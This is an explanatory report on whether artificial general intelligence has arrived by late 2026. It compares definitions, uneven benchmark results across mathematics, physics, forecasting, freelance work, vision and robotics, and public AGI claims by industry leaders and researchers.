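METR's working definition falls between the company definitions and the surveys. To count as AGI, a system has to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. The reference to months is useful because a system that can do every part of a project may still be unable to finish the whole project. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention how long the work takes, and Amodei asks only for hours, days or weeks.

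These differences affect how to read a prediction. If Hassabis gives a later date for AGI than a Metaculus forecaster, he may expect the same rate of progress but have a harder threshold in mind. If Amodei predicts powerful AI sooner than LEAP's experts predict AGI, their disagreement is larger than the gap between the dates, because his standard is a Nobel Prize winner and theirs is only a 90th-percentile professional.

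## How uneven are the abilities of today's AI?

The best AI systems of late 2026 do some intellectual tasks better than any human but others worse than most adults. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Compared with human ability, the gap is probably even wider than these scores suggest, because hardly anyone could solve the mathematics problems, while many office workers handle business workflows every day. To tell which tasks AI does better than people, one needs to know not only the scores but also what each test involved and which humans, if any, took it.

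### Mathematics and physics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

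The comparison with humans is demanding, since generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude's search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore shows what a mathematician and Claude can do together. Explaining the proof has also been harder than finding it. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version produced more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

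AI reached this level very quickly. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof but still trailed top mathematicians.

Some other results needed much less human expertise. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that people with no formal training in mathematics prompted some of the agents that solved open problems. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it use tools. For the paper's own test, specialists contributed 50 unpublished physics problems, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. Many change the setup of a published calculation, for example by moving it from five dimensions of spacetime to four. A solver has to find or remember the original, rebuild it and adapt it correctly.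 Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists much longer.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for less than $3 each on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. The comparison with humans is less solid because it relies on estimates of how long experts would need, and no group of physicists took the test. Still, Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so Astra's breadth within theoretical physics is clearly superhuman.

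The same two models did far worse when they had to carry out a whole research project. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own past research into 56 tasks. The agent receives a short brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and hand in numerical results and a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every essential requirement on a checklist that the physicist wrote. Opus 5.5 had the best pass rate, 27.4 percent. Astra, which is nearly perfect at physics calculations, passed 23.2 percent.

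When You and colleagues had physicists review Astra's failed attempts, 48 percent involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning, 34 percent poor physical intuition and 27 percent weak use of the literature (an attempt could have several faults). Astra seldom failed because it didn't know enough physics. In one typical failure, the agent checks its result with a method that depends on the same wrong assumption, so the check can't reveal the mistake. In another, it keeps adjusting the wrong part of a calculation because it hasn't recognized what matters most.

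These pass rates suggest that current agents are well below the physicists who did the projects. They don't show that AI is worse than a typical physicist at such work, because nobody has measured how agents compare with other physicists. The original research took more than 8,000 hours in total, or over 140 hours per task, whereas each agent had a limit of ten hours. The physicists' own papers and manuscripts scored 96.2 percent on the checklists, but the physicists wrote those checklists after finishing the research. Another physicist given the same short brief might well miss a reference or an idea that the original researcher considered essential.

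### Forecasting and freelance work

AI is about level with professionals at forecasting, so it may be weaker there than in medical diagnosis, where MAI-DxO easily beat generalist physicians. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

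Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. Most bots were much weaker than the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, while superforecasters sometimes do better by ignoring exciting news. That weakness is plausible, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer and admits that its evidence from client work comes from a small sample. The company also cites Metaculus contests in which professionals won "by a large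 margin", but that was not true of the two 2026 contests.

AI is behind professionals at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators find an agent's work on real, paid freelance projects at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name scores 41.3 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for Astra and 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

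This standard is demanding, because the agent has to match a specialist who was good enough to be hired. It is also realistic for a client. Someone who gave Fable 5.2 ten such projects could expect about four satisfactory results and would have to inspect all ten to find them.

### Learning on the job, seeing and physical work

The weakest results come from tasks people hardly think of as intellectual. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 professional roles and have five levels each. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on what it should have learned earlier. The best system passed 47.7 percent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks.

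Those figures may reflect a failure to learn, but ordinary mistakes could produce almost the same result. Suppose an agent has a 75 percent chance of passing any level it attempts, however much experience it has, and each failure ends the run. It would finish all five levels about 24 percent of the time and clear about 46 percent of the levels overall. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to compare how the agent does on the later levels with and without its earlier experience.

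The results for vision are much easier to interpret, because people took the same test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) consists of 85 puzzles of 17 kinds that require looking around an image carefully, for example to count regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. Three people are a small sample, but their scores ranged only from 94.1 to 97.6 percent, so testing more people would be unlikely to close a gap of 85 points. These results date from July, and both companies have released stronger models since.

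*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. Most adults would succeed at nearly all of them. Models do better in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes housework difficult for robots, such as worn grippers, slippery dishes and objects that nobody thought to model, so the higher score doesn't show that success on real tasks has risen from 12 percent to 65 percent.

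### One model, two scores

Testers also have to choose a harness, and the choice can make the difference between a mediocre score and a perfect one. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple-looking puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and an AI system loses points if it takes more.

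According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that kept its reasoning between requests. These are its best scores with each harness, and they come from different settings for how long the model thinks. At the longest setting in both harnesses, the gap is nearly as big, with scores of 62.7 and 98.6 percent.

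OpenAI had already used an earlier model to work out why this happens. A model writes out private reasoning before each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

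Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 percent with a little reasoning per move to 62.7 percent with the most, presumably because longer reasoning let it reconstruct what it had forgotten. When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning.

Both scores are correct, but they belong to different systems. ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For a comparison with people, 99.9 percent is the fairer figure, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. In the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it learned these games faster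 than the typical person who completed them. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many jobs.

A low score on another test may also mean only that the model can't do the task in the particular harness the tester used.

### Why are the abilities uneven?

The unevenness probably comes partly from how companies train a model after it has learned to predict text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Repeating this over a huge number of problems can produce great skill, but it requires a quick and reliable check. A computer can check a proof in Lean, a numerical answer in physics or a program that has to pass tests, but it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking.

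The results support this, but only indirectly. In the physics projects of You and colleagues, Opus 5.5 produced numbers that passed the automatic checks in 45.8 percent of its attempts, but it passed overall in only 27.4 percent. So in about two-fifths of the attempts with correct numbers, it still failed a requirement that took judgment to assess. The vision puzzles are a clear exception, because models did terribly at them even though they have exact answers that a program could check instantly. Checkable answers seem to help only if companies train models on similar tasks. Outsiders rarely know which tasks those are, so they can't test this explanation properly.

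Differences in the amount of training data are another likely cause. Physicists have published an enormous number of calculations, and a model can be trained on them all. Nobody has described how to load a dishwasher in anything like the same detail. Chandra and colleagues found good evidence that models draw on memorized literature. When they reran their test without internet access, Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 and Opus 5.5's stayed at 46, even though a person would have had to look up a background paper to understand the notation in at least one of the problems.

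Knowing the literature is not enough, though. On the problem that moves a calculation from five dimensions to four, two weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra also struggles with research projects in the same field, despite the plentiful data. One possible reason is that physicists publish finished results and leave out most dead ends, so a model sees few examples of someone realizing that an approach isn't working.

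A third cause is that models stop learning when their training ends. A company fixes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Any later information has to fit in the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, or in notes that the harness saves. Without notes, a model that handles customer complaints doesn't get better with practice.

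Results on ARC-AGI-3 help narrow down where this weakness lies. Astra learned unfamiliar games very efficiently when the harness kept its reasoning available, and it invented a compact notation to track objects and its plans. So, at least in simple games, Astra can learn but has difficulty keeping what it has learned. Notes can help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with fixed weights that store lessons from feedback on their work, and finds that one model's notes are also useful to another. People can't pass on experience so easily. But written lessons work best for knowledge that can be put into words, such as a company's refund rules, and may help less with skills that people acquire through practice.

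Long tasks are difficult even when they require no new learning. The context fills up, the harness has to cut or summarize it, and the agent may lose a detail that it needs later. Small errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting 100 steps right, unless it notices and corrects some of its mistakes. At 99.9 percent per step, its chance would be about 90 percent.

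The evidence for the role of context is the strongest of the four, because OpenAI tested it in an experiment. The score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only how memory was handled and kept the same model and games. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an older comparison that also supports a role for context. On AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Companies have since replaced those agents, so the exact numbers no longer matter. Better memory wouldn't fix everything, because some errors, such as when an agent checks its result against its own wrong assumption, don't come from forgetting.

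All four explanations concern broad types of task, so they don't account for why a model solves one problem and fails another that looks almost identical. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this in a small artificial network that must work out one quantity to predict another. As the network learned to make the predictions, it also learned to work out the first quantity, but unreliably, which accounted for some of its wrong predictions. Something similar may happen in large models, but researchers can't yet check because they rarely know which intermediate skills a real task requires.

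### Are the gaps closing?

On every test with a comparable earlier result, the gap has shrunk, often within months.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Professionals' lead over the best bots at forecasting | 20 points (spring 2025) | 0.26 points (summer 2026) |
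| ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's own harness | 0.4% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Whole physics projects | 9.5% (Opus 5) | 27.4% (Opus 5.5) |
| Simulated robotics | 27.6% (Fable 5.1) | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) |

Lists of things AI can't do have become outdated. Early in 2026, Todd pointed out that frontier models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only the images on the screen.

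Optimists read this trend as a sign that most current weaknesses are temporary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that one model's failure is no evidence about what the next one can't do, and that researchers should repeat such tests on each new model. Repeating the tests is a good rule, but the claim about evidence is too strong, because a fourth generation of models is more likely to fail if the previous three failed in the same way. The case for optimism is stronger when it rests on the causes of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. If that continues, the models of late 2027 will have a large advantage over today's.

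On the skeptical reading, individual weaknesses disappear but the unevenness remains. The freelance results support both readings, since the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year while the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. The remaining failures may also be harder to eliminate than the earlier ones. Agents have moved from tasks of a few hours to tasks of several days, but they still have trouble when a project is long, the goal is vague and they have to notice what matters. Companies can also train on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which raises scores faster than ability at other tasks.

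The skeptical reading looks somewhat stronger than it is because testers replace tests that AI has mastered with harder ones, as ARC Prize has done twice. There will therefore always be a new test that AI fails, even if the failures matter less each time. How much the remaining weaknesses matter depends on how much human work they affect.

Both readings also depend on measurements that become less reliable as tasks get longer. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *METR Time Horizons*, a March analysis, calculated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this type of training took up a substantial share of companies' computing power. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic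 suggests that the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

The optimistic reading is better supported for any particular weakness. If a weakness were a lasting limit, its score would stay low through several generations of models, even with good harnesses and companies trying hard to raise it. No score in the table has done this. Housework by real robots is the most plausible candidate, but a single figure of 12 percent can't show a trend. The skeptical reading is more convincing for the overall pattern, because AI is improving where it is strong as well as where it is weak. Between June and November, the largest advance was in mathematics, where it was already strong.

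## Has the change to general AI already happened?

Although current systems have uneven abilities, several well-known people have said since 2023 that general AI is here. They used different definitions or gave none, and most added reservations that the headlines left out.

### What people have claimed

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, they pointed out that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas says. He treats level of ability as a separate question, so he wasn't claiming that those models were as good as people at most tasks.

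In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a more ambitious case in the journal Nature. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent, a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarizes for the University of California:

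- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models already meet the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require the third because few humans meet it. One of their examples is a Turing test from March 2025, according to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Briefly's digest of the essay. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for humans.

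Later that month, *AGI is Here* (2026), a widely discussed forum post, claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. Its four criteria were that the system can reason about new problems, make original plans, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. When commenters asked for evidence, the author replied that the post wasn't meant as a rigorous argument and came from "freaking out about the state of things".

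Sam Altman made a grander-sounding claim on a podcast in July: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes very rapid. A system could greatly accelerate AI research while remaining bad at most other jobs, so one can believe that the singularity has begun but AGI hasn't arrived. Altman was more cautious about AGI. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

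OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when he presented Astra to reporters on September 3. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He expected people to look back one day and ask when AGI was created, and said "it might be about this model". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era".

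Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI did not declare AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes him as saying he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, but its headline leaves this out. He also avoided a formal declaration when reporters asked about one. Still, his opinion is hard to separate from the company's position, because he is OpenAI's president and was launching its product at the time. He got most of the publicity of an announcement without committing OpenAI to a testable claim.

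Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the claim with the fewest caveats, writing on X, "AGI has arrived." Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduces the whole post, in which Huang also congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used in training, the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, and another 400,000 Nvidia chips on the way. He did not define AGI. Under the loose definition he used in 2024, the claim would be easy to defend by choosing suitable tests.

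A few days earlier, Huang had said something different on an earnings call. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, published on September 1, quotes him as saying, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI." He could consistently believe that AI has passed a milestone and that the milestone is unimportant, but "AGI for many tasks" is a strange phrase, since the "general" in AGI means that the ability isn't confined to particular tasks. On the call, Huang was describing a long list of strong results, and on X he left out "for many tasks," the words that made this clear. TechSpot (2026) notes that he had also declared AGI earlier in the year, and that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he offered no evidence to support it.

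### Is a broad system a general one?

Agüera y Arcas has an argument for his claim, which one can lay out as follows:

1. Language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including many that nobody trained them for.
2. A system that can do this is general.
3. A general artificial system is AGI, however well or badly it does the tasks.
4. Therefore, language models are AGI.

The first premise is now hard to dispute. Agüera y Arcas attributes it to the unusual task on which companies train these models. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that human brains are different, because people who lose their language through brain damage can still do math, play chess and compose music. That doesn't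 refute Agüera y Arcas, who thinks that linguistic ability and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model. Models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Todd rejects the third premise, arguing that AGI has to handle at least as wide a range of tasks as humans do, and about as well. In early 2026, Todd listed things that AI did worse than almost all humans, including organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, flying a drone, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. The list predates Astra, and some of it may be out of date, but Todd's argument would hold if even one or two items were still true.

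Agüera y Arcas can reply that Todd is talking about level of ability, and that a general system can be weak. The history of the term supports him, since researchers adopted "AGI" as a contrast to narrow AI. Todd wants a stricter definition because, if today's models are called AGI while the economy grows at its usual pace, people may conclude that AGI doesn't matter much and be unprepared for a system that really can do almost everything humans do. Most people who read that AGI has arrived will probably think of such a system, so someone who means only breadth should say so.

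One commenter on *AGI is Here* applies a much stricter standard than Todd, arguing that an AI system is narrow if it can't do every computer task that a typical person can. By that rule, a colorblind person would have narrow intelligence, since most people can tell red from green on a screen. Another commenter repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of hikers climbing into a cloud. The hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, and the exact moment doesn't matter, but at some point they have to rope themselves together. On this view, it is more useful to ask which precautions AI now requires than whether it has become AGI.

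Joscha Bach rejects the second premise because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more efficiently. Current models need enormous amounts of text and computing power, so in his view their breadth isn't the right kind. Needing so much text is a problem for tasks that nobody has written much about, such as dealing with a new disease or the habits of a particular company, though it doesn't matter to a customer who wants a contract drafted.

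The evidence on learning is mixed. When its harness preserved its reasoning, Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the typical person who completed them. This is evidence against the idea that current models are simply bad learners. But Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Bach finds that earlier training inefficient. Defenders of the models can answer that people don't start from nothing either, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody has a good way to account for evolution in the comparison, so Bach's objection does more to describe how models and people differ than to prove that models lack generality.

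### Does a machine have to master what no human does?

Critics often say that AI can't be AGI until it excels at everything people do. Chen and colleagues reply with a question: which human? Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarizes their point. If "everything humans can do" means the abilities of all the best humans combined, then no individual person has general intelligence. "We don’t expect a physicist to match Einstein’s insights," the essay points out, yet nobody thinks that an ordinary physicist lacks general intelligence. The full argument runs:

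1. People have general intelligence, although no person masters every field.
2. Machines should face the same standard as people.
3. So a machine can have general intelligence without mastering every field.
4. Current models have enough breadth and depth to meet the human standard.
5. Therefore, current models have general intelligence.

The first three steps are convincing, and they are a good answer to anyone who demands a discovery like general relativity before calling a machine intelligent. But they only remove one objection to the claim that the change to general AI has already happened. The argument for that claim depends on the fourth step, and that is the step Todd's examples call into question.

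The gaps in a person's abilities are mostly unlike those in a model's. A physicist who knows nothing about contract law could learn it in a few years, and in the meantime can remember last week's meeting and hire someone to fix the bathroom. Todd's list consists of things nearly everyone can do, so a model's failures at them can't be dismissed on the grounds that no person masters every field.

Chen and colleagues have a possible answer to this. Johnson reports their view that many qualities people associate with human thinking are not essential to general intelligence. Someone with severe amnesia, for example, can't store new memories but may still reason, converse and solve problems, and it would be absurd to say they had no general intelligence. So a model that forgets everything between sessions could have general intelligence too. But a person with severe amnesia can't do most jobs without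 a lot of help. The comparison therefore supports calling the models intelligent but gives no reason to think they can do what most people do.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to the essay, also points out that Chen and colleagues begin by discussing general intelligence and then slip into the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Many forecasters and companies use AGI to mean a machine that can do most of the work people do. One can accept that Claude is intelligent in the way an individual person is and still deny that AGI, in that sense, exists.

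A human standard can avoid the "which human?" objection. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, a description that many real people meet. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, so a test can find a large gap without using an imaginary human with every skill as the standard.

Duraisamy agrees with much of the essay but qualifies it. After years of calling AGI a distraction, Duraisamy now believes that "AjoGI" is here. The *j* stands for jagged and the *o* for operational, which means judging models by what they do, not how they do it. Duraisamy adds that AGI without the *j* "isn't far away". "AjoGI" seems to describe the models of early 2026 more accurately than either "AGI" or "not AGI", although the term is unlikely to catch on.

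### Does beating humans at very hard tasks prove greater intelligence?

People rarely spell out the third argument, but it probably explains why a famous theorem makes them think of superintelligence:

1. AI has done intellectual tasks that no human could do.
2. Anything that can do the hardest intellectual tasks can also do the easier ones.
3. Therefore, AI exceeds human intelligence in general.

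The second premise is a decent rule of thumb about people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so a person who can prove new theorems can almost certainly follow a tangled line across a picture. The rule fails for machines, and pocket calculators have been a counterexample for decades. In mid-2026, AI was already solving research problems in mathematics but failed most of the visual puzzles that people found easy.

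Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people failed to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't give an example, and critics of AI have made similar predictions that turned out to be wrong, but the results for slightly older models suggest that he was probably right as of September.

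Ben Goertzel disputes the first premise. He told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. This may well be true if he was describing his own work with the model, but it is almost certainly false of Astra's abilities as a whole, since its range within theoretical physics alone is probably beyond any one physicist.

The charge about creativity is harder to settle. Claude contributed a crucial idea to November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a standard of creativity that excluded this idea would also exclude nearly all human mathematics. Goertzel could answer that Claude isn't Astra, that a mathematician guided the search, and that proving a known conjecture takes less originality than thinking of one worth proving. The last point has some support from the physics projects on which agents do badly, often because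 they fail to see what matters. The evidence now favors crediting AI with creative solutions, but there is much less evidence that it can find worthwhile problems on its own.

Chen and colleagues don't rely on this argument, since they say AGI doesn't require revolutionary breakthroughs. Anyone who combines it with the argument about human imperfection applies a double standard by citing a theorem as proof that AI exceeds people, then dismissing AI's failures at simple tasks because people aren't perfect either. Failures at things almost everyone can do have to count against AGI if superhuman results count in favor of it.

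### Ten tasks and a bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. He complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had written down his own test almost two years earlier, together with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected much faster progress. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on ten tasks. They expected ordinary adults to manage four of them, experts to manage two more, and only the most capable humans to manage the rest:

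| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it |
| | Do the same for a new novel |
| | Write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language |
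| The most capable humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books |
| | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries |
| | Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

AI has to write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

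The rules avoid several problems with older tests. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but the bet allows some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task also counts if AI could do it but nobody has tried, so an untried task can't hold up the bet as an old video game has held up the Metaculus question. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in robotics.

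The threshold of eight is very high. A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the other four. Converting proofs now looks achievable, since Astra has done it for one major result, although the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. For the eighth task, the system would have to write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Hardly any humans would pass, so Forrester, a consulting firm, reasonably objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

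Marcus and Brundage's wording partly answers this complaint. They called eight out of ten "strong evidence" that AI had become general, so a system with a lower score could still be general. The test is therefore better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out, and Marcus can't refute Huang simply by pointing out that Astra hasn't done eight of the tasks. Failure at the first four would damage Huang's claim much more, because ordinary adults can do those. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus used a lower threshold in a forecast in early 2025, when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

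Forrester reaches the opposite conclusion by using a much less demanding definition. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own "across domains" by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It also described four stages, and it now says that Astra has reached the first, "competent AGI". To its credit, Forrester published these criteria thirteen months before applying them. But the first stage only requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision". Such a system is narrow AI by the usual definition, and it doesn't meet Forrester's own definition of AGI either. Forrester also admits that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends and is weak at collaborating.

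### What had anyone tested Astra on?

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers had proposed. It published the comparison on September 10, a week after the launch, and noted that none of those tests is generally accepted.

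By then, testers had evaluated Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Its scores were near perfect in mathematics, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and below 50 percent on a test of business workflows. These results are evidence of broad but uneven ability, so they support the claim that Astra is general in Agüera y Arcas's sense much more strongly than the claim that it matches people.

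Astra had no direct results on other proposed tests. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could only cite earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The survey of older proposals that the society cites also includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which it has to do jobs that people are paid for. None of Astra's headline scores comes from a robot or from holding a job. These missing results don't mean that Astra failed the tests, but four days after Huang's post there was still no evidence on several abilities that researchers have long considered part of general intelligence.

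Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI also presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra was used afterward to formalize and verify it. So although the proof shows what OpenAI can build, it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

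The same caution applies to combining results from different companies. Claude's part in the Riemann hypothesis, Astra's results on puzzle games and MAI-DxO's diagnoses come from separate systems, and no single system has shown that it can do all of these at a superhuman level. Chen and colleagues are right that it is unfair to compare a machine with an imaginary human who has everyone's talents, but treating several systems as one machine when comparing AI with a person is equally misleading.

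Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is the most impressive single result supporting the claim that it is AGI. Brockman posted on launch day that the benchmark was "now saturated", meaning that it had become too easy to be useful for measuring further progress. ARC Prize praised Astra's progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize warns against treating saturation as proof of AGI. Most people can learn the benchmark's games, so failing to learn them would show that a system lacks something people have, but a system may learn them and still lack other human abilities. Walsh similarly says that the test measures only one part of AGI.

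Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's confidence, but it also means nobody can confidently say that Astra isn't AGI.

### Can anyone check OpenAI's claim?

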